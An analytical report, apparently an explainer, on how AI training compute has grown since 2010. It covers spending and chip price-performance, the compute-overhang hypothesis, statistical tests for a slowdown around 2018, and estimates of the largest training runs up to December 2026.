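Shorter number formats also explain why compute grew faster than cost and 32-bit price-performance would imply. Cost grew 2.4-fold a year and 32-bit price-performance 1.38-fold, which multiply to about 3.3-fold, well below the measured 4.2-fold growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) puts the gain from shorter formats at eightfold over ten years, or about 1.23-fold a year, which raises the product to about 4.1-fold. The close match is partly luck, because the three estimates cover different models and periods, but the gain from shorter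 formats is about the right size to fill the gap.

More recent figures are higher for both spending and price-performance. Epoch AI found that the price-performance of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, which is an improvement of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%). This estimate weights each chip by its sales and multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip does not score higher merely for using shorter numbers. Price-performance improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Measuring over a single year could therefore have given almost any rate between those two.

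Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI gives no uncertainty interval for this figure. It may not be an independent measurement, because dividing the fivefold growth in compute by the 1.49-fold growth in price-performance gives nearly the same number.

On a logarithmic scale, 2.4-fold growth in cost accounts for 61% of 4.17-fold growth in compute, and 3.5-fold growth in cost accounts for 78% of fivefold growth in compute. Higher spending was the larger factor in both cases, which matches Epoch AI's conclusion about the whole period since 2010.

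These figures cover only the final run. Cottier's team estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, once experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments are included. By their estimate, hardware costs for the whole development process rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that company-wide spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but these amounts include running its models for customers.

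### Why were developers willing to pay?

Developers had a reason to spend more if they expected larger runs to produce better models. In 2018, OpenAI wrote that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance, at least within many existing fields. Kaplan and colleagues later quantified this relationship in their scaling laws. A developer could train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and predict the loss of a much larger model before paying for it, which made a large run a less risky investment. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade had come from larger scale.

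The scaling laws cannot explain why growth accelerated around 2010, because Kaplan's team published them in 2020. Early developers had only a series of encouraging results, such as AlexNet's win at ImageNet. They did not need much more evidence, because a run on two gaming cards cost little. Even AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive model of 2017 in Cottier and colleagues' data, cost only about $600,000 by their main measure. Predictability mattered more as costs rose, since a company is unlikely to buy $800 million of hardware without good reason to expect results.

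Revenue also came too late to have started the fast growth, but it helps explain why that growth has continued. Epoch AI found that after each company reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, OpenAI's revenue grew 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, although Anthropic's growth later slowed to 7-fold. Revenue on this scale gives developers money for larger runs and makes it easier to raise more.

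Spending has nevertheless exceeded profits. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was an operating loss of $5.2 billion, before items such as interest and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says the largest developers plan infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, substantially more than their current profits. Developers are therefore motivated more by expected returns than by present ones. Cottier's team argued in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024) that developers will struggle to raise enough capital unless investors believe the returns will justify the costs.

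### The compute overhang

Epoch AI has suggested that compute could grow so quickly in the early years because there was a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018, when experiments were small relative to the computing power already available. Once developers saw that deep learning improved with scale, they could expand quickly by using more of the existing hardware. Rising budgets do not explain this early growth, because few developers were spending much at the time. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed.

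A simple model shows what this explanation implies. Let *A* be the largest run that the available hardware allows and *C* the largest run that anyone carries out. While *A* is much larger than *C*, developers can increase *C* faster than *A* grows. When *C* catches up, it can grow only as fast as *A*. If *C* grows by a factor *g* each year and *A* by a smaller factor *h*, an overhang that starts at *R* = *A*/*C* lasts for

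$$T = \frac{\log R}{\log g - \log h}$$

years. Epoch AI's estimates of frontier growth are 6.9-fold a year for 2010 to mid-2020 and 4.2-fold after 2018. With round values of 7 for *g* and 4 for *h*, an overhang that lasted from 2010 to 2018 must have started at (7/4)⁸, or about 90. The largest runs of 2010 would have used about a ninetieth of the compute they could have used.

By the same calculation, the overhang in 2012 was still about 29-fold. AlexNet's run took 11 card-days, and a dozen gaming cards could do 29 times as much in four weeks. Many research groups could have afforded a dozen cards, but according to OpenAI, they mostly lacked the software and infrastructure to use many GPUs together. The overhang explanation therefore works best in combination with OpenAI's stages of parallel training. Cheap hardware left room for larger runs, and each new method let developers use more of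 that room.

The explanation is weaker on why growth slowed. At the peak speeds that Cottier's team lists and 33% utilisation, a 30-day run of 10²² FLOP would have needed about 1,460 of Nvidia's K80 chips from 2014 or 615 P100s from 2016. It would have needed only 94 of the V100s that Nvidia released in 2018, provided that the software could make full use of 16-bit numbers. So a threshold of 10²² FLOP was a serious obstacle in 2016 but much less of one by 2018, the year in which Epoch AI places the slowdown.

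Money was not an obvious barrier in 2018 either. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of the time used hardware worth less than $10 million. It also pointed out that companies already had much larger fleets of chips for running their models and could use some of those chips for training. In that sense, an overhang still existed after it should have been used up by Epoch AI's account. Counting only chips with connections fast enough to train one large model could reconcile the two, but then *A* depends on what developers have chosen to build, and no one has measured it independently of the trend it is supposed to explain.

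Epoch AI says it is not confident in the explanation and lacks the information to tell what caused the slowdown. The estimated date and size of the slowdown also depend on the statistical model and the treatment of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Testing the explanation directly would require records of how many suitable chips the leading developers owned in the 2010s and what share of those chips their largest runs used.

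## Has the growth rate changed again since 2010?

Growth in the largest training runs probably slowed sometime between 2016 and 2020, although the size of the slowdown depends heavily on a few models. The growth rate for notable models as a whole shows no clear change since 2010. The first sign of a slowdown was a period when the record for the largest run seemed to barely increase.

### The apparent stall after 2018

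*“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) added newer models to OpenAI's chart almost three years after OpenAI published its 3.4-month doubling time. The compute of the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. Lyzhov estimated that AlphaGo Zero took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, only about 1.6 times as much.

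Lyzhov estimated that a run on the old trend line would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The factor of 100 is, if anything, too low, because doubling every 3.4 months from AlexNet gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by April 2021, or 1,600 times GPT-3's total. No plausible estimation error could explain a gap of that size, so the 3.4-month trend had ended.

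The extent of the stall is much less certain. An earlier estimate put the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for *StarCraft II*, at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have kept the record roughly on trend. Lyzhov argued that this figure was based on a misreading of DeepMind's account, in which 600 agents had each trained for the full 14 days, and calculated 2.0 × 10²³ instead. A reader then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that carry them, and put the total at 6 × 10²². The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40. Epoch AI now lists 1.1 × 10²³.

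The estimate for AlphaGo Zero matters even more, because Lyzhov measured later growth from it. Epoch AI's current table gives much lower figures, 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Master. By those figures, neither system was ever the largest model, and the record changed quite differently over time. The table below shows some of the models that held the record.

| Date | Record holder | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth since the row above |
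|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Unsupervised image-learning system | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | |
| September 2016 | GNMT, Google's translation system | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 11,000-fold in 50 months |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101, an image-recognition network | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 1.3-fold in 19 months |
| September 2019 | Megatron-BERT, a language model | 2.2 × 10²² | 2.5-fold in 16 months |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14-fold in 8 months |
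| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a language model | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.2-fold in 14 months |
| April 2022 | PaLM, a Google language model | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.8-fold in 8 months |

In this version of the data, the longest stall ran from late 2016 to the summer of 2019. Lyzhov saw almost no growth between May 2018 and May 2020, but in this data the record rose 36-fold over that period. The record tends to rise in bursts, so a flat stretch of a year or two is weak evidence that the underlying growth rate has changed.

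The table also shows that the size of the apparent slowdown can depend heavily on the break date. If the series is split at GNMT, the doubling time lengthens from 3.8 months before it to 7.7 months after it, which looks like a severe slowdown. If the split is at ResNeXt-101, less than two years later, the doubling time only lengthens from 5.0 to 5.8 months. GNMT was unusually large for its date, so splitting there makes the earlier growth look faster and the later growth look slower.

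### One trend or two?

Sevilla and colleagues proposed in 2022 that training compute had followed two separate trends since late 2015, a period they called the Large-Scale Era. Companies had begun training a few very large models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones. Across 16 of these models in the main analysis, compute doubled every 9.9 months, while compute for ordinary models continued to double about every six months.

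They used this idea to explain why OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months, while they had found one of 5.7 months for the whole decade. For a fair comparison, they fitted their data over OpenAI's period and over the years that followed. The numbers of models are in brackets, and the large-scale fits begin only in September 2015.

| Period | All models | Ordinary models | Large-scale models |
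|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 – December 2017 | 3.7 months (31) | 4.5 months (24) | 3.0 months (7) |
| December 2017 – February 2022 | 4.5 months (62) | 4.2 months (47) | 8.7 months (15) |
| September 2012 – February 2022 | 5.7 months (93) | 5.7 months (72) | 10.7 months (19) |

In the period OpenAI studied, training compute for the ordinary models alone doubles every 4.5 months. The seven large-scale models all fall in the second half of the period and lie well above the others, so a single line fitted to both groups is steeper, with a doubling time of 3.7 months. By this account, OpenAI measured a mixture of steady growth among ordinary models and the sudden arrival of a kind of project that used much more compute.

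Sevilla's team also considered a simpler explanation, in which a single trend slowed after 2017, with its doubling time rising from 3.7 to 4.5 months. They preferred the two-trend account because it seemed to predict later models better and because they believed the large projects reflected a sharp change in funding.

Their figures raise a problem for both explanations. Among all models, the doubling time is 3.7 months in the first half of the period and 4.5 months in the second, but 5.7 months over the whole period. This can only happen if the second trend line starts below the end of the first. The first line reaches about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, while the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, some 20 times lower. The ordinary models show the same pattern, with a fivefold drop.

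Total compute for AI research presumably did not fall 20-fold in a month. More likely, the fitted lines are too steep because they cover short stretches of very scattered data. The 95% interval for the doubling time in the first period runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the 5.7-month estimate for the whole decade. The difference between OpenAI's figure and the later one may therefore need less explanation than either account provides.

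### Were the largest models a separate category?

Sevilla and colleagues calculated a *Z*-score for each model to decide which were large-scale. They took the logarithm of its compute, subtracted the mean for models published at about the same time, and divided by the standard deviation of that group. From 2016 onwards, a model with *Z* above 0.76 counted as large-scale. They chose the threshold to select models they had already picked out as large by eye on the chart.

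A rule that selects models more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean will always produce a group of large models, even if there is only one trend. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 22% of values lie above that threshold. Sevilla's rule selected 20 of 83 models, or 24%, so the size of the large-scale group is not evidence that it was a distinct category.

A clear gap between the two groups would be better evidence, but the data do not seem to have one. Sevilla's team named 13 systems that could reasonably go in either group, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and Google's Switch language model. When they lowered the threshold to 0.6 and then 0.54, the large-scale group grew from 20 models to 26 and then 32, but its doubling time rose only from 10.3 months to 10.7 and then 11.6.

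The slower growth within the group is more informative, because the rule does not produce it automatically. If large-scale models were just the top fifth of a single population with a constant spread, they would grow as fast as the rest. Their slower growth means ordinary models were catching up with them. But the evidence is thin, because the 95% intervals for the doubling time overlap slightly, at 7.6 to 21.9 months for large-scale models and 4.6 to 8.5 months for ordinary ones.

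AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero also strongly affect the result. In the 2022 dataset, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model. AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much as AlphaGo Master, and no model exceeded it until August 2021. AlphaGo Zero came near the end of the series in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, so its unusually high value makes the fitted line steeper and can make growth up to 2018 look fast. Both systems come early in a series from late 2015 to 2022, so they flatten the line and can make later growth look slow.

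The argument from funding depends on uncertain cost estimates. Sevilla's team cited estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3, but warned that these were rough. They added that it was hard to tell without inside knowledge whether the large projects were a new category or continued an existing trend.

They also suggested several reasons why growth among the largest models might have been slow. One was the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when some graphics cards sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times their list price. The shortage could help explain why the record rose only 1.2-fold in the 14 months after GPT-3, but not a slowdown that began before 2020. Another was the difficulty of splitting one model across many machines, which required specialised engineering teams. They also mentioned limited budgets and the possibility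 that companies had trained larger models without disclosing them. The study has no direct data to support any of these explanations.

### How researchers test for a break

In 2024, Epoch AI fitted several curves to the same data and compared them, instead of dividing models into categories by eye. Besides the single line, the kink and the jump, it tried a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising and approaches infinity at a finite date. For the kink and the jump, it tested many break dates and kept the best one that left at least ten models on each side.

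The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) offsets the better fit of the more flexible curves with a penalty for each extra parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here *k* is the number of fitted parameters, *n* is the number of models and *L* is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed data are under the fitted curve. A lower BIC is better. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds ln 333, or 5.8 points, so it has to improve the fit by more than that to lower the BIC. On a common scale, a difference below 2 is insignificant, 2 to 5 is weak evidence and 5 to 10 is strong evidence.

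A few unusual models could still produce a large BIC difference. Epoch AI used the bootstrap to check for this. It drew 1,000 random samples from the list of models, with some models appearing several times and others not at all, and repeated every fit on each sample. If a break appears in nearly all of the samples, it doesn't depend on just one or two models.

Epoch AI also used tenfold cross-validation, which measures how well a curve predicts data it was not fitted to. It divided the AI models into ten groups, fitted each curve to nine of them and measured the average squared error on the tenth, then repeated this until every group had been the test group. Adding a break that only fits noise in the data should not reduce this error.

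### What Epoch AI found

The table compares each type of break with a single line. A negative BIC difference favours the break, and "jump" means a line that can change both its level and its slope.

| Sample | Type of break | BIC difference | Resamples that favour it | Best date | Growth per year after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | Kink | +6.2 | 42% | December 2018 | 5.6-fold |
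| Notable models | Jump | +9.5 | 46% | December 2018 | 4.6-fold |
| Frontier models | Kink | −37.9 | 100% | January 2018 | 3.3-fold |
| Frontier models | Jump | −44.2 | 100% | June 2018 | 4.4-fold |
| Frontier, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | Kink | −20.9 | 100% | January 2018 | 4.2-fold |
| Frontier, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | Jump | −19.2 | 100% | August 2018 | 4.8-fold |
| Ten largest language models | Kink | −14.9 | 98% | June 2020 | 5.0-fold |
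| Ten largest language models | Jump | −15.5 | 98% | June 2020 | 6.7-fold |

Constant growth of 4.1 times a year fits the training compute of notable models from 2010 to May 2024 about as well as any alternative. If the growth rate did change, the best fit is an acceleration, but it could have happened at any time between late 2013 and late 2023. Allowing for this change left the cross-validation error at 3.27. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

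The data would not have revealed a recent change in any case. For notable models released after February 2022, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. The lower limit corresponds to a doubling time of about 20 months, close to the pre-2010 trend, and the upper limit to about 3.4 months, the trend OpenAI reported in 2018. Just over two years of data were therefore not enough to distinguish the two.

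Frontier models show much clearer signs of a slowdown. Their compute grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but every resample favoured a break. Epoch AI put recent growth at 4.2-fold a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9) from a kink around 2018. This estimate leaves out the two AlphaGo systems, which Epoch AI considered atypical because they used most of their compute to simulate games. The revised estimates in its current table strengthen the case for leaving them out, since the two systems would not stand out with those values.

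With the AlphaGo systems included, Epoch AI also reported growth of 3.3-fold a year after the break. That figure comes from the kink model, but the jump model has a better BIC on the same data, by 6.3 points. Its line can drop after AlphaGo Zero and then rise more steeply, which gives growth of 4.4-fold a year. The outliers therefore affect the estimate of recent growth much less than the 3.3-fold figure implies. Without them, the two models' BICs differ by only 1.7 points, so the data barely distinguish growth of 4.2-fold a year from 4.8-fold.

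Cross-validation gives weaker support for the slowdown. With the AlphaGo systems included, adding a kink reduces the prediction error from 0.74 to 0.63. Without them, a kink reduces it only from 0.53 to 0.51, and a jump raises it to 0.54. Epoch AI rejected a break in Google DeepMind's own models because a jump raised the prediction error, even though BIC favoured it by 34 points. By that standard, the kink in the frontier trend only just passes without the AlphaGo systems.

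Hyperbolic growth fits the frontier data poorly. Its BIC is about 37 points worse than that of a single line, and it was preferred in none of the resamples. Among notable models, its BIC is only 2.7 points worse, and it was preferred in 24% of resamples.

#### Language models

Compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, much faster than for other models. Epoch AI's explanation is that developers began with small language models and scaled them up quickly until they reached the size of the largest models in any field. Growth among the ten largest language models slowed to 5.0-fold a year (90% interval 3.1 to 7.3) in mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3.

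The starting date probably exaggerates the fast phase. Epoch AI started its series with the Transformer in June 2017, partly because it had only 21 estimates for earlier language models. Its current table lists 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the Transformer and nearly 900 times as much for GNMT, from nine months earlier. Developers of language systems could therefore already do very large training runs, and a series that started in 2016 would show less catching up. The kink in 2020 is good evidence that growth in training compute changed for Transformer-based models, but not that it slowed again that year for AI as a whole.

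#### Lohn's analysis

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had already found a slowdown in a different selection of Epoch AI's data, which included only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A line with a kink scored 32 BIC points better than a straight line. By a similar measure with a smaller penalty for extra parameters, the straight line had a one in fifty million chance of being the better description.

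Lohn's result confirms that the slowdown does not depend on Epoch AI's top-ten definition, but it is not independent evidence because both analyses use the same database. Lohn's selection is also more sensitive to outliers, since a single very large model raises the record and excludes many later models until developers catch up. According to Epoch AI, growth in Lohn's data slowed after around 2017, the year of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

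Lohn attributed the slowdown to diminishing returns. On a set of programming problems, raising a model's training budget from $10 million to $100 million would increase the success rate only from about 65% to 75%. As further evidence, Lohn noted that the time between OpenAI's GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000.

Companies kept scaling up training compute despite the longer gaps between models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 65 times GPT-3's total, which is 4.6-fold growth a year over 1,000 days. No developer could have sustained the earlier pace for long. GPT-2, which OpenAI released eight months after GPT-1, used about 100 times as much compute.

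### How reliable are these tests?

Ordinary significance tests for a break assume that the researcher chose the date in advance. The best-known test, proposed by the economist Gregory Chow in 1960, compares the errors from a single line with the errors from two lines, one on each side of that date. If a researcher instead tries every date and reports the best one, a large improvement in fit is much more likely to occur by chance.

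Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how much stricter the test has to be when the date of a break is unknown. For one changing parameter, the 5% threshold for the test statistic is 3.8 when the date is known and about 9 when a researcher searches the middle 70% of the data for a break. These thresholds do not strictly apply to a trend over time, so they are only a rough guide here. In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this approach to several breaks at unknown dates. A researcher would need their method to test 2010 and 2018 together.

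Epoch AI published ordinary chi-squared probabilities for its fits, from which the test statistics can be calculated. For a kink, the statistics are about 11 for notable models, 51 for frontier models, 35 for frontier models without the AlphaGo systems and 27 for the largest language models. The values for the three slowdowns are far above the stricter threshold. The value for the possible acceleration among notable models is only slightly above it, which helps explain why the different measures give conflicting results for that case.

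The same calculation suggests that Epoch AI's BIC figures are somewhat conservative about adding a kink. They match the published probabilities only if a kink counts as three extra parameters, but it needs just two, a date and a change of slope. With two, the BIC difference for notable models would fall from +6.2 to +0.4, so the fits with and without a kink would score almost equally. A heavier penalty is defensible because searching for a date can improve the fit more than adding an ordinary parameter does. For frontier models, adding or removing one parameter doesn't change the conclusion.

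#### Models in the sample are not independent

Both BIC and the simple bootstrap treat each model as independent evidence, but a group of very large models raises the threshold for later models to enter the running top ten. Some entries are also near-duplicates from a single project, such as the three Megatron models from Nvidia that Epoch AI's table lists with the same publication date. One project can therefore count as several confirmations of the same trend, and resampling the list does not correct for this.

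A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose that each model's distance from the trend line has a correlation of *ρ* with that of the model before it. A sample of *n* models then holds only about as much information about the slope as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, the effective sample shrinks to a third of its size, and the test statistic falls in about the same proportion. For frontier models without the AlphaGo systems, it would drop from 35 to about 12, still above 9. If *ρ* is 0.6, it would drop just below 9. Epoch AI did not report this correlation. Cottier and colleagues did adjust for correlated residuals when they compared two estimates of cost growth in a similar top-ten sample, but nobody seems to have made a comparable adjustment to the tests for a break in compute.

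Sparse data for the early years could also make growth appear to slow when it didn't. Epoch AI's current table contains only ten notable models for 2010 and 2011 together, compared with about 60 for 2021 alone. With so few models, the top ten includes typical ones, but as the number per year rises, it is increasingly limited to the very largest. This shift makes the top ten's growth look faster at first, and the effect then fades. After 2018, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year for frontier models and 4.1-fold for all notable models. One would expect such similar rates if the top ten had previously gained ground partly because of this selection effect.

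Epoch AI checked whether the result depended on the number of models in the running group. A break was preferred in every resample for every group size from 5 to 20. But all these groups come from the same database, so the check does not address its uneven coverage. A better test would use a list of the largest training runs compiled to the same standard for each year.

#### Which conclusions hold up?

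The safest conclusion is that the 3.4-month doubling trend ended, because compute fell so far short of it that no statistical test is needed. It is also fairly safe to conclude that compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, with no established change in the rate.

A slowdown among the largest models is likely but less certain. It appears under several ways of choosing the models, and it remains when the AlphaGo systems are excluded. The exact year is much less reliable. With those systems excluded, Epoch AI's interval for a kink runs from October 2016 to August 2019, and its interval for a jump from September 2014 to June 2020. The article describes such intervals as 80% in some places and 90% in others. Even these wide intervals do not account for dependence between models.

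Little evidence supports a lasting division into two trends with different growth rates. Epoch AI stopped using the *Z*-score rule in 2024 because the running top ten was less sensitive to outliers. Under the old rule, it had found that large-scale models grew only 2.3-fold a year from 2016 to 2022. The largest training runs after 2022 used far more compute than that rate would have predicted.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

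More recent estimates show no sign of a further slowdown among the largest language models. Epoch AI reports in its 2026 dashboard that training compute for the top five has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), or about 10,000-fold in total. The 2024 analysis had the same central estimate but a wider interval, 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives nearly the same rate, 4.8-fold a year.

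These rates are averages for the whole period since 2020, so they can hide a recent change. If growth had been 5.5-fold a year for four years and then 3.5-fold a year for two, the six-year average would still be about 4.7-fold. Testing for such a change would require fitting curves with and without a later break, as Epoch AI did in 2024.

In its September 2025 database summary, Epoch AI put the growth rate for notable models since 2010 at 4.4-fold a year, slightly above the 4.1-fold estimate from May 2024. The newer figure is within the earlier estimate's 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6.

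*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 3.5-fold growth a year, or a doubling every 6.6 months. It fits one line through twelve hand-picked models, from AlexNet to the largest runs expected in 2026, which is much weaker evidence than Epoch AI's larger samples. It also assumes about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the 2026 runs, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025.

The choice of models has mattered even more since 2024, because the largest models are no longer necessarily the most capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year.

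## How large are the largest runs now, and is growth still on trend?

The largest training run with a public compute estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth up to that point was close to the trend of the preceding years. The leading developers have released many models since, but have disclosed too little for outsiders to estimate the training compute reliably. If the trend had continued, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but there is no public evidence of a run that large. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because a developer could have done such a run without disclosing it.

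### The largest known runs

The estimates below from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4 come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The list grades estimates differently from Epoch AI's main database, so GPT-4's estimate is "low-precision" here but "speculative" there.

| Release | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.1 × 10²³ | Published parameters and tokens | – |
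| April 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Published parameters and tokens | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and length of the run | Low-precision |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores and hardware | Low-precision |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and company statements | High-precision |
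| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Approximate figure from Epoch AI's research summary | – |

Training compute rose about 1,600-fold in the 5.1 years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.2-fold a year. This is near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval of fourfold to sixfold a year for growth since 2020. But GPT-3 was unusually large for its date, so starting from it understates the growth. Epoch AI's central estimate of fivefold a year depends less on any single model, because it comes from a line fitted to the top five models at each date.

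The increase was uneven. Grok 3 used about nine times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had announced 14 months earlier. Grok 4 followed five months after Grok 3 and used only 9% more compute. At fivefold annual growth, it would have used nearly twice as much as Grok 3.

Both of the largest estimates are for models from xAI, a company that has been fairly open about its hardware. To check that the trend does not depend on xAI alone, one can use GPT-4.5 as the endpoint instead, but the estimate in the table is probably much too low. In a separate breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the two ends of the range give:

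40,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 165 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The benchmark-based figure is between a half and a ninth of these figures. The hardware calculation deserves more weight, because Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the FLOP total. Benchmark scores also understate the compute of a model that performs poorly for its size, as GPT-4.5 seems to have done. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online publication Transformer, quotes Epoch AI's Josh You as saying that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

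Training compute grew 4.1-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5 if GPT-4.5 used 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the midpoint of the range estimated from hardware. Using the benchmark estimate instead, growth was only 3.1-fold a year. If the hardware evidence is right, the trend up to early 2025 therefore holds without counting xAI's models.

### Why the record is hard to read after mid-2025

Even before then, developers seldom published compute figures. Only one of the 33 entries on Epoch AI's list of models, Inflection-2, rests on a total that the developer announced. Eight entries, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI believes, based on their performance and their developers' resources, that they exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, rests mainly on a remark that training had cost "a few tens of millions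 of dollars". Another 22 models may have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

As a fallback, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the calculation in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese language model, the estimate was 4.6 times the known value.

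The method works even worse for recent models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so part of their score comes from compute spent after training. Epoch AI therefore doesn't apply the method to them, although they are the kind of model that developers now release as their best. Better algorithms also make newer models look larger than they are, which is why Epoch AI did not infer a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

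Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025. The headline trend on Epoch AI's dashboard also appears to rest on data that end in 2025. Epoch AI updated the dashboard in November 2026, but the total growth it gives for the top five models since 2020 is about 10,000-fold. At fivefold a year, that growth would take 5.7 years, from January 2020 to around September 2025. Growth to November 2026 at the same rate would have been about 60,000-fold. The figures are rounded, so they only roughly date the end of the data, but they make the dashboard poor evidence that growth stayed on trend during 2026.

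In September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though far more capable models were available by then. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, according to its *Our latest work*. No well-documented compute estimate appears to exist for either model, or for any other closed frontier model of 2026.

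The database also leaves out undisclosed models, and it adds every model some time after training ends. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed that the largest models of any period would probably become public and that most of the missing models would be smaller. That assumption was reasonable for counting models, but it does not help determine the size of the current record, because a developer can announce a model and keep its compute secret.

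### What the trend implies for December 2026

Grok 4 came out 1.4 years before December 2026. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run by then would be:

5 × 10²⁶ × 5^1.4 ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The target would be 3.5 × 10²⁷ with fourfold annual growth and 6.1 × 10²⁷ with sixfold, the limits of Epoch AI's interval. Changing the starting point makes a larger difference. Fivefold annual growth gives about 8 × 10²⁷ from GPT-4 and about 1.1 × 10²⁸ from GPT-3. Both figures are higher than 5 × 10²⁷ because Grok 4 was already below the fivefold trend from either model, so 5 × 10²⁷ is a fairly lenient target.

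The next table shows how different sizes for the largest run of December 2026 would change the measured growth rate.

| Largest run in December 2026 (FLOP) | Growth per year since Grok 4 | Growth per year since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (no increase) | 1.0-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 1 × 10²⁷ | 1.6-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 2.7-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 5.2-fold | 4.4-fold |
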